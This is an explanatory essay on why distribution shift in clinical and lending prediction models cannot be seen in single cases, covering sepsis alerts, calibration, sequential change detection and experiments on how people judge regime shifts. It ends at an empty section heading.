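# Why distribution shift is invisible at the level of individual cases

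## Distribution shift and the person who reviews one case

Distribution shift, which medical writers often call dataset shift, is a difference between the data developers used to build or validate a predictive model and the data the model receives in use. Even if the model stays the same, its predictions can become worse when the patients, borrowers, laboratory equipment or economy change. A common safeguard against bad predictions is case-by-case review, in which a professional accepts, changes or rejects the model's output for one person at a time. Such a reviewer can look at every prediction and still miss the decline, because it is an increase in how often the model is wrong over many cases.

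One such reviewer is a doctor on a hospital ward who receives sepsis alerts. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals run software that scores every patient for it. One widely used product, the Epic Sepsis Model from the health-records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes and shows an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. The other reviewer, an invented one, is a loan officer at a bank who sees a predicted risk of default for each applicant, say 4%, and decides whether to lend.

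### What a model learns and what validation establishes

Developers of a sepsis model start from past hospital stays for which they know both the inputs (age, laboratory results, medication) and the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis). An algorithm then searches for the combinations of inputs that most often went with the outcome. The result is only a statistical link. Similarly, the bank's model contains, in compressed form, how often people in the bank's old records with high debts and a short employment history stopped paying, but not why they stopped.

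Before anyone uses the model, its developers validate it by running it on cases they didn't use to build it and counting how often it is right. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that this count describes those cases but cannot certify the model in general, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. In one of their examples, 17 centers in seven countries recruited patients with ovarian tumors. At specialist oncology centers 26% of the tumors were malignant, compared with 10% at the other centers, and every model tested separated malignant from benign tumors better at the oncology centers.

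The sepsis model varies in the same way. Wong and colleagues studied it across 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, each of which had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

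### The measures of accuracy

Discussions of degradation commonly use four measures, and a study of the sepsis model reports numbers for three of them. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals, with the alert threshold at 25. Per 1,000 hospitalizations, 33 patients developed sepsis, and the model flagged about 20 of them, along with about 120 of the 967 who did not develop it.

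*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 62% in the full data. *Specificity* is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 87.6%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, here about 20 out of 140, or 14.5% before the counts were rounded. Only the positive predictive value describes the ward doctor's situation, because she starts from an alert and does not know who has sepsis. It also depends on what counts as one case. Tuttle and colleagues got 14.5% by treating a whole hospitalization as one case. When they assessed the model's predictions hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the figure fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

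*Calibration* is agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies, and it matters most to the loan officer, whose decision depends on the number itself. If the bank's model is well calibrated, about 40 of every 1,000 applicants given a 4% risk will default. If 80 default, the model is badly calibrated at that risk level, even if it still ranks safer applicants below riskier ones. The sepsis score is not a probability, as Tuttle and colleagues point out, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk.

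### Five kinds of shift

Write *x* for the inputs, *y* for the outcome, and P(*y*|*x*) for the risk that goes with given inputs.

In *covariate shift* the mix of inputs, P(*x*), changes while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give the example of an urban hospital that may begin to admit a different population after it acquires rural primary care practices. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) mentions economic trends that change a population's socioeconomic situation from year to year. A bank may then receive more applications from people with low incomes, even though the risk at any given income and debt stays the same. A model's accuracy can still fall, because the model only approximates the true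 relation and its errors cluster among the kinds of people who were rare in its training data.

In *prevalence shift*, the share of cases with the outcome, P(*y*), changes, but people with the outcome look the same as before, and so do people without it. Sepsis incidence at the four health systems ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. If sensitivity and specificity were fixed at the Boston values, the positive predictive value would be 10% at the lowest incidence and 28% at the highest. But specificity differed between systems. It was 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 83% at Michigan, so MetroHealth had a higher positive predictive value (20% against 13%), even though it had the least sepsis of the four and Michigan had far more.

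Suppose a bank expands into a region where 8% of borrowers default instead of 4%, and where defaulters and repayers each look on paper like their counterparts at home. By Bayes' rule, the odds of default then roughly double for every applicant, so a file that used to mean a 10% risk now means about 19%. The second assumption fits lending less well than medicine. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) limits prevalence shift to problems in which the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms, but a default comes after the loan file.

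In *concept drift*, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so the same inputs carry a different risk. The University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020 because the pandemic had set off spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, explain that the link between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed. They also cite changes in who the patients were, so the episode was probably not purely concept drift. University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a significant jump in alerts across the hospitals, even though canceled surgeries had reduced patient numbers. The loan officer would face concept drift if his bank had built its model in years of low interest rates. After a steep rise in rates, an applicant with the same salary and the same variable-rate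 mortgage has less money left each month and is more likely to default.

*Subgroup shift* is the hardest of the five to notice. Groups already present in the validation data become more or less common, and no single case looks unusual. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, give the example of an algorithm that developers test on people of all ages and doctors then use mainly on the elderly. We can use the Boston data to calculate the possible effect of such a shift. The model's specificity was 99.2% for patients under 34, 91.1% for those from 34 to 69, and 67.8% for those over 69. Suppose that the over-69s go from about a quarter of hospitalizations to half, with 40% in the middle group and 10% in the youngest, and that nothing changes within any age group.

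| Per 1,000 hospitalizations | Boston age mix | Older mix |
|---|---|---|
| Patients over 69 | 244 | 500 |
| Patients with sepsis | 33 | 47 |
| Right alerts | 20 | 30 |
| False alerts | 120 | 185 |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 65% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 14.0% |

False alerts rise by half, and the specificity the hospital relied on no longer holds. Yet the doctor finds that almost the same share of her alerts are right, and every 78-year-old she sees is an ordinary patient of a kind the model has handled before. A similar shift would occur in lending if a bank signed an agreement with a trade association and self-employed borrowers, who have always been harder to predict, rose from a tenth of its applicants to four tenths.

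Koch and colleagues showed that checking inputs one at a time helps little here. They applied ODIN, an out-of-distribution detection method, to images of handwritten digits. Such methods check whether each input is unlike the data on which developers validated the model. When the model had trained on every digit except 5 and then received only 5s, ODIN flagged 80% of them. When the model had trained on all ten digits and then received only 5s, ODIN flagged 4%, which is no better than chance, since the method rejects 5% of ordinary images at the setting they used. Digits are a toy problem, but the reason for the failure applies beyond them. Each 5 resembles thousands of images the model trained on, and only the absence of the other digits is unusual. Statistical tests on whole batches of cases can detect that absence.

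*Measurement shift* is a change in how an input is recorded, coded or captured, so that the same person yields different data. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly deteriorated when the hospital switched data-management programs. The new program stored identical clinical measurements in a slightly different form. Van Calster and colleagues warn that even a stricter measurement protocol than the one used for the development data may make a model perform worse. At the bank, a redesigned application form might ask for household income where the old one asked for the applicant's own. A married applicant then looks richer than she would have a month earlier.

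Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count both changes of scanner and changes in the mix of patients as covariate shift, since both affect the images. That grouping is reasonable for choosing a repair, but the two changes differ for someone reviewing a single case. A new scanner may leave a trace in each image, but no single image shows that the mix of patients has changed.

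### An error and a rate of errors

The ward doctor can catch individual errors. When an alert leads her to examine a man who is dehydrated after surgery but has no sign of infection, she recognizes the alert as false and dismisses it. But at the Boston figures, six of every seven alerts are false even when the model performs exactly as its evaluation found. If the positive predictive value had dropped to 10%, nine in ten would be false, and this patient would have looked no different. The loan officer has the same problem when a borrower with a stated risk of 4% defaults. About four in every hundred such borrowers are expected to default, and nothing in this borrower's file shows whether the rate has risen to eight in a hundred.

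Degradation is a change in the rate of errors across a set of cases, so it cannot be seen in any single case. One example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues summarize an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. At the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The overestimate had grown from a factor of about 1.4 to a factor of 2.7, while the model's ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic decline. A patient with a predicted risk of 7.6% was likely to survive at both the start and the end of the period, so one such survival would not have revealed the change.

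Someone who judges one case at a time cannot, in general, tell from the case whether the model has degraded. An experienced doctor also remembers other cases, and she may think that last winter's alerts were better than this winter's. When she makes that comparison, she is pooling cases from memory rather than reviewing the patient in front of her.

A person reviewing one case lacks three things that would help her detect distribution shift. The first is the base rate, or how often something happens in the whole population. To read a false alert as a sign of trouble, the doctor would need to know how many of her hospital's alerts are normally false and how common sepsis is this month, and the patient's chart contains neither figure. The second is outcome feedback, or learning what happened after the decision. The loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and he never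 finds out about the applicants he refused. Specialists who monitor models have the same trouble. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, a study of four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organization, found that late outcome labels and documentation delayed monitoring based on outcomes. The third is access to the inputs. The sepsis score comes from 66 features, according to Tuttle and colleagues, and a doctor who sees a score of 31 has no practical way to check how each feature entered the record.

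Some shifts are visible in a single case. A body temperature of 98 in a column that should hold degrees Celsius is clearly wrong. Finlayson and colleagues also ask clinicians to notice when a model's predictions disagree with their own judgment, as happened with the fevers of 2020. No patient in the older ward in the table above would reveal the shift in either way.

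## How little one outcome says about a risk score

Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 3% risk of default, the loan officer approves the loan, and two years later the borrower stops paying. Even if the model is well calibrated, about 3 in 100 borrowers with that score will default, and this may be one of them, so the officer can't conclude from this default alone that the model was wrong.

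A single default on a loan scored at 3% does not justify rejecting the model, even though scientists often reject a hypothesis that gave the observed result less than a 5% chance. The officer has many borrowers, and if he rejected the model at every default, he would reject a perfect model in about 95% of groups of 100 borrowers with a true risk of 3%. Each default is also weak evidence that the risk has changed, because a default would be only 1.5 times as likely if the true risk had risen to 4.5%. A single outcome can prove a stated risk wrong only when that risk is 0% or 100%.

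### Why nobody can test one person's risk

More data about the borrower would not settle the matter, because a person may not have a single correct risk. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next 12 months. The usual way to estimate it is to find people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking and a few other habits, and calculate the share who died within a year. The result depends on which characteristics the statistician chooses. If she adds more to match Sam more closely, the group shrinks until only Sam is left.

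This is the reference class problem, which also affects loans. If 2% of homeowners and 6% of self-employed people default, neither figure is the right one for an applicant who is both. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reports that valid prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks, and argues that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members.

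A single outcome cannot show afterwards what the risk had been, as *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains. A person survives the next five years or doesn't, or repays a loan or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the event to see how often it comes out each way. Suppose that three of every hundred loan applicants were certain to default, the other 97 were certain to repay, and nothing in their files separated the two groups. The bank's records would look the same as if every applicant had a 3% risk. When one of them defaults, a loan officer cannot tell whether that borrower had a 3% risk and bad luck or a 100% risk that nobody could have seen.

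Dwork and her coauthors therefore ask whether anyone could refute the predictions by observation, rather than whether the predictions are true. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patient files, some with the real outcome and some with an outcome drawn at random according to the program's prediction. The program passes if the board cannot tell the two kinds of file apart. In the basic version, the board sees one file at a time, but the definition compares how often it gives a particular verdict on real files and on simulated ones, so one verdict on one file cannot show whether the program passes.

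Dawid comes to a similar view through calibration. He describes a weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where wet and dry days alternate. The forecaster passes the simplest check, since it rains on half the days, but fails a check of only the odd-numbered days, which are all wet. Dawid's strictest check covers every group of days that someone could pick out using the information the forecaster had. Two forecasters who use the same information and both pass this check must agree more and more closely over time.

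Even this result doesn't determine any one person's risk. Dawid notes that one can usually change the forecasts for a finite number of people without affecting whether the whole series passes the long-run checks. The bank could have given our borrower 60% instead of 3%, and the results would be the same. In a footnote he denies that objective individual risks exist, but he doesn't want to abandon the idea of individual risk. He thinks we can have some limited confidence in a forecaster's figure for one person if her probabilities have matched the outcomes in many suitable groups.

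His account also applies when the officer overrules the model. Suppose the officer learns that an applicant with a score of 3% is about to lose his job, and puts the risk at 30%. Both figures can be valid, because each is relative to the information behind it. If the model is calibrated, better-informed forecasts for all the applicants it scores at 3% will vary widely but average about 3%. The officer's correction may well lead to a better decision about this loan, but it is not evidence that the model has become worse. His forecasts would be evidence of that only if he made them for many applicants scored at 3% and they averaged well above 3%.

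### Guarantees that hold for groups

A patient or borrower might still want a guarantee that applies to them personally, and statisticians have worked out how far one is possible. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a doctor who tells each patient how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, say by 10 to 15 mmHg. Developers can easily guarantee that such ranges are right for 95% of patients on average by using split conformal prediction. They set some past patients aside, measure how far the model's predictions missed their actual results, and make the ranges wide enough to cover 95% of those misses. The method works with any model and requires only that new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones. But the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for more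 than 95% of the older ones.

Each patient would prefer a 95% guarantee that applies to people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues recount earlier proofs that, without assumptions about the data, any method with such a guarantee for continuous measurements must produce ranges of infinite average width. They then consider a weaker guarantee of 95% for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. No method can do essentially better at this than giving everybody ranges that are right 99.5% of the time, which are extremely wide. The guarantee becomes workable only when it covers a limited collection of groups, such as groups of similar patients. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates these limits and describes several later attempts to find a useful relaxation.

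Those results concern quantities such as blood pressure, whereas the loan officer's model gives a probability. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) covers that case. It considers an interval around each person's probability that contains the true value 95% of the time, whatever the data look like. When files are so detailed that no two are identical, the intervals stay wide however many past cases there are. If every applicant had a 3% risk, Barber's formula would give an average width of at least 30 percentage points. The reason is similar to the one in Dwork's example. Records in which everyone has a 3% risk look the same as records in which a tenth of the applicants have a 30% risk and the rest have none, so the intervals have to allow for both. A bank can get narrower intervals by assuming that people with similar files have similar risks, but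 those intervals may miss the true risks if the assumption is false.

So the guarantees that can be checked all concern groups. To check calibration at 3%, the bank counts defaults among all borrowers with scores near 3%. Multi-calibration, which Dwork and colleagues connect closely to their own test, is stricter. It requires calibration within each of a list of subgroups, so the bank needs enough borrowers at each score in each subgroup. To check a 95% range, a hospital counts how many patients' results fell inside their ranges. No such count can check the claim that one particular borrower had a 3% risk. The group guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. A shift changes that distribution, so someone has to count again afterwards.

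### The evidence in one outcome

Although one outcome cannot refute a score, it can count slightly for or against it. To measure how much, we need a rival claim. Suppose that the economy has worsened and borrowers with a score of 3% now default at a rate of 4.5%. Write *p*₀ for the stated risk and *p*₁ for the suspected new one. The *likelihood ratio* of an outcome is its probability if the shift has happened, divided by its probability if it has not:

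- for a default, *p*₁/*p*₀ = 0.045/0.03 = 1.5
- for a repayment, (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀) = 0.955/0.97 ≈ 0.985

By Bayes' rule, each outcome multiplies the odds of a shift by its likelihood ratio. An officer who thought there was a 10% chance of a shift should raise it to about 14% after one default, or lower it to 9.9% after one repayment. If the outcomes are independent, their ratios multiply, so 26 repayments cancel one default.

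*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) interprets a claimed probability as a set of betting offers that a doubter can accept. If the model's 3% is right, fair odds on a default are 97 to 3. A doubter who starts with $1 and bets as though the risk were 4.5% has $1.50 after a default and about 98.5 cents after a repayment. The amount she ends up with is the likelihood ratio. If the 3% is correct, she has at most a one in twenty chance of turning her dollar into $20, however long she plays. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence against the model, but a single default is weak evidence because it takes her only to $1.50.

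One default would be stronger evidence against the 3% score if the rival claim were that this borrower was certain to default. The likelihood ratio would then be 1/0.03, or about 33, which would take the doubter past $20 at once. But she would have to make that bet before knowing the outcome, and she would lose everything if the borrower repaid. After the fact, anyone can say that whatever happened was bound to happen. For a single default to make a bet placed in advance reach $20, the rival risk would have to be at least 60%.

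### How many outcomes it takes

It is easier to add evidence than to multiply it, so statisticians take the logarithm of each likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A default adds 0.4055 nats to the evidence for a shift to 4.5%, and a repayment subtracts 0.01558. If the shift has happened, the average evidence per loan is

*D* = *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) log((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) = 0.045 × 0.4055 − 0.955 × 0.01558 ≈ 0.0034 nats.

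This expected logarithm is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the new distribution of outcomes and the old one. It measures how quickly someone can learn from the outcomes that the old distribution no longer holds.

The rule for turning *D* into a number of cases comes from sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with evidence arriving one piece at a time. Abraham Wald founded it in the 1940s. In the one-sided version of his test, the observer multiplies likelihood ratios as the cases come in and stops when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false-alarm probability she will accept. For α = 5% she stops at 20, like the doubter with her $20. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test can do much better. Any test that keeps the false-alarm probability at α and is certain to detect the shift eventually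 needs, on average, at least

*n* ≈ log(1/α)/*D*

cases. For the loans, log 20 is about 3.0, and dividing it by 0.00336 gives about 890. Wald's own test needs slightly more, because the last default usually carries the total past the threshold, but the average cannot exceed about 1,010.

In 890 completed loans, we would expect about 27 defaults if the 3% were still right and about 40 if the risk had risen to 4.5%. An officer who makes 100 such loans a year needs about nine years to see 890 outcomes, assuming he records every one and starts counting when the shift begins. Nine years is only an average, and the actual time varies widely. A loan also counts only once it is completed.

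In practice nobody knows when a shift will begin. If the officer started counting too early, the loans from the good years would count as evidence against a shift. Before a change, the log-likelihood ratio has a negative average, as *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) points out, and here it is about −0.0030 nats a loan. After ten good years and 1,000 loans, the total would be about −3.0, and it would then take about 880 loans after the shift to bring it back to zero.

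E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the *cumulative sum* procedure, or CUSUM, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe in their survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. After each case the observer adds the new log-likelihood ratio to the running total, and whenever the total would fall below zero she resets it to zero:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ),

where *Z*ₙ is the log-likelihood ratio of case *n*. She raises an alarm when *W* passes a threshold. Good years then leave no debt behind. With a threshold of 3.0, eight defaults in a row would trigger an alarm, whereas one default followed by 26 repayments would leave the total at zero.

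A CUSUM left running will eventually raise a false alarm, so Wald's α no longer makes sense as a measure. Page instead used the average number of cases before a false alarm, usually written γ. Lorden showed in 1971 that when false alarms are very rare, the worst-case average delay in detecting a change is about log γ/*D*, and that no procedure can do better to a first approximation. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the same bound for a slightly different definition of delay. Under either definition, the delay grows as the divergence *D* shrinks, so any method that uses only the outcomes takes a long time to detect a shift that leaves little evidence per case.

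The estimate of 890 loans is optimistic in other ways too. It assumes that the officer knows the new risk would be 4.5%, but he would not know what size of change to look for. Agrawal and colleagues show that looking for a change of unknown size takes extra cases when the change is small, though the extra factor grows very slowly as the change gets smaller. Their results also assume independent cases. If a factory closes and 15 of its workers default in the same month, those defaults are weaker evidence about the model than 15 unconnected ones.

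### Alerts on a ward

The ward doctor is better placed than the officer. Consider a sepsis model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, close to the Boston figures. Suppose the share of patients with sepsis falls from 6.7% to 2.9%, a large change but within the range Wong and colleagues found across four health systems. For every 1,000 patients, correct alerts fall from 40 to 17, while false alerts rise slightly from 93 to 97. The positive predictive value falls from 30% to 15%.

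Each false alert now multiplies the odds of a shift by 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21, and each right alert multiplies them by 0.15/0.30, or one half. The divergence is

*D* = 0.15 log 0.5 + 0.85 log 1.214 ≈ 0.061 nats,

which is 18 times the evidence in a loan. Dividing 3.0 by 0.061 gives about 49 alerts. Among 49 alerts the doctor would expect about 15 to be right at the old rate and about seven at the new one. If she sees three alerts a week, follows each to its outcome and writes it down, she will have enough evidence in about four months. Without a written tally she has to rely on her impression, which is a much less dependable instrument.

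Whether a reviewer can detect a shift therefore depends on how large the change is and how many outcomes she knows. For small changes, halving the size roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. The next table applies the same formula to the bank, with a stated risk of 3% and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| True default rate | One default multiplies the odds of a shift by | Average evidence per loan (nats) | Completed loans needed | Time at 100 loans a year |
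|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.17 | 0.0004 | 7,300 | 73 years |
| 4.5% | 1.5 | 0.0034 | 890 | 9 years |
| 6% | 2 | 0.012 | 250 | 2.5 years |
| 9% | 3 | 0.041 | 73 | 9 months |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the number of loans needed from 890 to about 1,370, a comparatively small increase. Evidence accumulates in proportion to the number of outcomes, so ten officers who each make 100 such loans a year can reach 890 in less than 11 months by pooling their records.

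What the doctor counts can matter just as much. In the older ward of the earlier table, the positive predictive value fell only from 14.5% to 14.0%, and the doctor would need to follow about 30,000 alerts to detect that change from alerts alone. But the same shift raised the share of sepsis-free patients who set off an alert from 12.4% to 19.4%. By the formula, detecting a change of that size takes about 150 patients without sepsis. Most of those 150 never set off an alert, so a doctor who looks only at alerts would not count them.

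## Missing base rates and how people judge change

A doctor who writes down every sepsis alert and its outcome still needs to know how often alerts were false in the past. If her last five alerts were all false, that may not mean anything has changed. With the earlier example's positive predictive value of 30%, seven alerts in ten are normally false, so five alerts have a 17% chance of all being false. If she wrongly believed that only four in ten used to be false, she would put that chance at 1% and conclude that something had broken.

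To notice that a model has become worse, a reviewer has to know four things:

- The *former error rate*, such as the 70% of alerts that used to be false.
- The *current error rate*, which takes many more than five alerts to estimate.
- The *normal variation*, or how far the rate moves by chance. A doctor who sees three alerts a week should expect about eight runs of five or more false alerts in a year, even if the model has not changed.
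- *How often shifts occur*. Take a shift that halves the positive predictive value to 15%. If the doctor gave it a 5% chance beforehand, five false alerts in a row should raise that to only 12%. If she gave it a 50% chance, they should raise it to 73%.

Doctors are most likely to know a model's former error rate, because validation studies report it, though often for other hospitals with other patients. They can know the current error rate only if someone is counting errors. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023) observe in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* that clinicians generally use prediction models for many years without reassessing them. Without a series of past counts, nobody can know how much the error rate normally varies either. Estimating how often shifts occur would require records of many models over many years.

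The loan officer has the stated risk, which is how often similar borrowers defaulted in the bank's old records. He learns the current default rate only if the bank waits for loans to end, counts the defaults and tells him the result.

Supplying the missing base rates might not solve the problem, because experiments show that people underuse base rates when they have them.

### Red and blue urns

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) tested how well people notice a change when they know almost everything about the process behind it. In their experiments, a computer draws balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before any draw, it may switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. The subject sees the balls drawn but not the urn, and has to work out whether the switch has happened.

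Two parameters determine how strongly a blue ball should make the subject suspect a switch. *Signal diagnosticity* is how many times more likely a blue ball is to come from the blue urn than from the red one. If the red urn is 60% red and the blue urn 60% blue, the diagnosticity is 1.5. It is 3 for a 75/25 split and 9 for a 90/10 split. *Transition probability* is the chance of a switch before any one draw. On the ward, false alerts would correspond to blue balls, and a shift to the switch.

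Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. Write *d* for the diagnosticity and *q* for the transition probability. After two blue balls there are three possible histories, with these relative weights:

- a switch before the first ball: *q* × *d*²
- a switch before the second ball: (1 − *q*) × *q* × *d*
- no switch: (1 − *q*)²

With 60/40 urns and a 5% transition probability, the weights are about 0.11, 0.07 and 0.90, so the chance that a switch has happened is 17%. With 90/10 urns and a 10% transition probability, the weights are 8.1, 0.81 and 0.81, and the chance is 92%. The same two balls justify mild suspicion of a switch in the first setting and near certainty in the second. Longer sequences work the same way, with one weight for each point where the switch could have happened.

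In the first study, 40 subjects at the University of Chicago each completed 18 rounds of ten balls. Across rounds, Massey and Wu combined the three diagnosticities with transition probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% to make 12 settings. The screen showed both parameters throughout the round. After each ball, the subject typed the probability that the switch had happened, and gained or lost up to ten cents depending on the answer's accuracy. After each round, the subject learned whether and when the switch had come.

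Massey and Wu then compared how far each subject's estimate moved after a ball with how far Bayes' rule would have moved it from the same starting point. After a blue ball, the typical estimate rose by 8.4 percentage points but should have risen by 15.8. It rose by 11.6 points instead of 23.1 in the setting with the most precise signals and the most frequent switches, and by 2.2 points instead of 5.6 in the setting with the noisiest signals and the rarest switches. Subjects reacted too little in 11 of the 12 settings, including these two. The shortfall in points was larger in the precise, unstable setting, but the shortfall as a share of the correct movement was larger in the noisy, stable one.

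Clearer evidence comes from a model Massey and Wu fitted to the estimates. It assumes that people apply Bayes' rule but use distorted parameters. The table compares the parameters shown on the screen with the values implied by subjects' estimates, calculated from the fitted model.

| Parameter | Value on the screen | Value subjects acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probability | 2% | 3.4% |
| | 5% | 5.8% |
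| | 10% | 7.1% |
| | 20% | 10% |
| Diagnosticity | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| | 3 | 2.8 |
| | 9 | 5.5 |

Subjects responded to the parameters, but far too weakly. They treated a tenfold difference in how often switches occurred like a threefold one. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, meaning that people attend mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. It leads to relatively more overreaction when signals are noisy and change is rare, and relatively more underreaction when signals are precise and change is common. The hypothesis does not predict whether people overreact or underreact overall.

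Random mistakes could produce part of this pattern. When the correct answer is close to 100%, nearly every mistake is an underestimate. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second study in which 32 undergraduates saw sequences of six balls, chosen so that the correct answer was about 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting. For example, the chance of a switch is 41% after three red balls and then three blue ones, with 60/40 urns and a 5% transition probability, and also after red, red, blue, red, blue, red, with 80/20 urns and a 15% transition probability. Random mistakes should then have had the same effect in every setting. But subjects gave higher estimates when the balls looked like a change and the parameters made one unlikely than when the balls didn't look like a change and the parameters made one likely. The difference was in the predicted direction in 23 of 27 comparisons between settings.

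In the third study, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. They changed their predictions 42% more often than someone following Bayes' rule would have. A student should start predicting blue once the chance of a switch passes 50%. Students did so when that chance averaged 11% in the noisiest and most stable setting, but waited until it averaged 90% in the most precise and unstable one.

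Massey and Wu trace system neglect to a distinction the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky drew between the strength of evidence and its weight. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and you have to guess which side. Four heads in five tosses look more convincing than 32 heads in 60. But only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters, so the longer sequence is better evidence. It gives odds of about 30 to 1 that the coin favors heads, while the shorter one gives about 13 to 1. A doctor may similarly be more impressed by a bad week than by a slightly worse year. Massey and Wu also cite later work in which psychologists argue that people generally judge the case in front of them with little regard to the class it belongs to.

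### Learning from experience

The parameters in Massey and Wu's first study changed with every round, so participants had little chance to get used to a setting. In *Learning to Detect Change* (2013), Li, Massey and Wu gave 240 participants 20 rounds each in a single setting, and after every round showed them which urn each ball had come from.

Participants improved slightly with practice, earning 84% of what a perfect user of Bayes' rule would have earned in the first four rounds and 87% in the last four. Most of the improvement came in settings with precise signals, or with moderately precise signals and frequent switches. With 60/40 urns and a 5% transition probability, performance got slightly worse, though the decline may have been due to chance. System neglect weakened over the 20 rounds but did not disappear. Thirty people who later did the urn task in a brain scanner also showed system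 neglect.

Li and colleagues think that inconsistent feedback makes learning harder. In a noisy setting, a blue ball is often followed by a red one, so a participant who has just raised her estimate seems to have been wrong. The frequency of such reversals accounted for 40% of the differences in learning between the 12 settings. This is a correlation across only 12 data points, and they caution that they did not vary the feedback directly.

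The doctor gets worse feedback than they do. Some of her alerts are still right after the model has deteriorated, and each correct alert seems to contradict her suspicion. Nobody tells her at the end of the year whether or when a shift happened.

### From the urns to the ward

Most professional work resembles the noisy, stable setting. In the earlier example of a default rate that rises from 3% to 4.5%, a default is exactly as diagnostic as a blue ball from the 60/40 urns. But it takes about 26 repayments to cancel one default, compared with a single red ball to cancel a blue one. In the ward example, a false alert is even less diagnostic than a default.

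Shifts are also probably rarer than the switches in the experiments. If a sepsis model shifts once in three years and a doctor sees three alerts a week, the chance of a shift before any one alert is about 0.2%, a tenth of the lowest transition probability in the first study.

If people behave at work as they did with the urns, a doctor who relies on impressions may decide after a run of false alerts that a sound model has failed, and begin to dismiss correct alerts. She may also miss a real shift, because false alerts can increase gradually without a striking run, and because subjects in the first study adjusted their judgments too little in almost every setting. Whether she suspects a change is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has changed.

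This is an extrapolation from the laboratory to the ward. The subjects knew both parameters and exactly what a switch would look like. A doctor does not have this information, so we might expect her to do worse, but the experiments did not test this. Massey and Wu point out that most decision makers do not know the parameters, and they leave open how people would work them out. But a doctor can know about causes of change that an urn does not have. In April 2020, for example, she did not need to infer from her alerts that something had changed, because she knew there was a pandemic.

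Subjects reacted too little overall when they typed probabilities, but too much overall in the third study, when they had to choose a color. A doctor deciding whether to act on an alert is also making a choice, so the third study may be the better guide to her behavior. Massey and Wu also suggest, though they did not test it, that people who benefit from the old state of affairs may be slower to notice that it has ended. This might apply to a hospital manager who chose the sepsis software.

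Li and colleagues suggest that organizations keep better records, make people wait before they react to a sign of change, and adopt policies that limit people's freedom to react to noise. For the doctor, that could mean reporting a suspicion but treating alerts as before until someone has checked the hospital's figures.

### Heart surgery and a falling death rate

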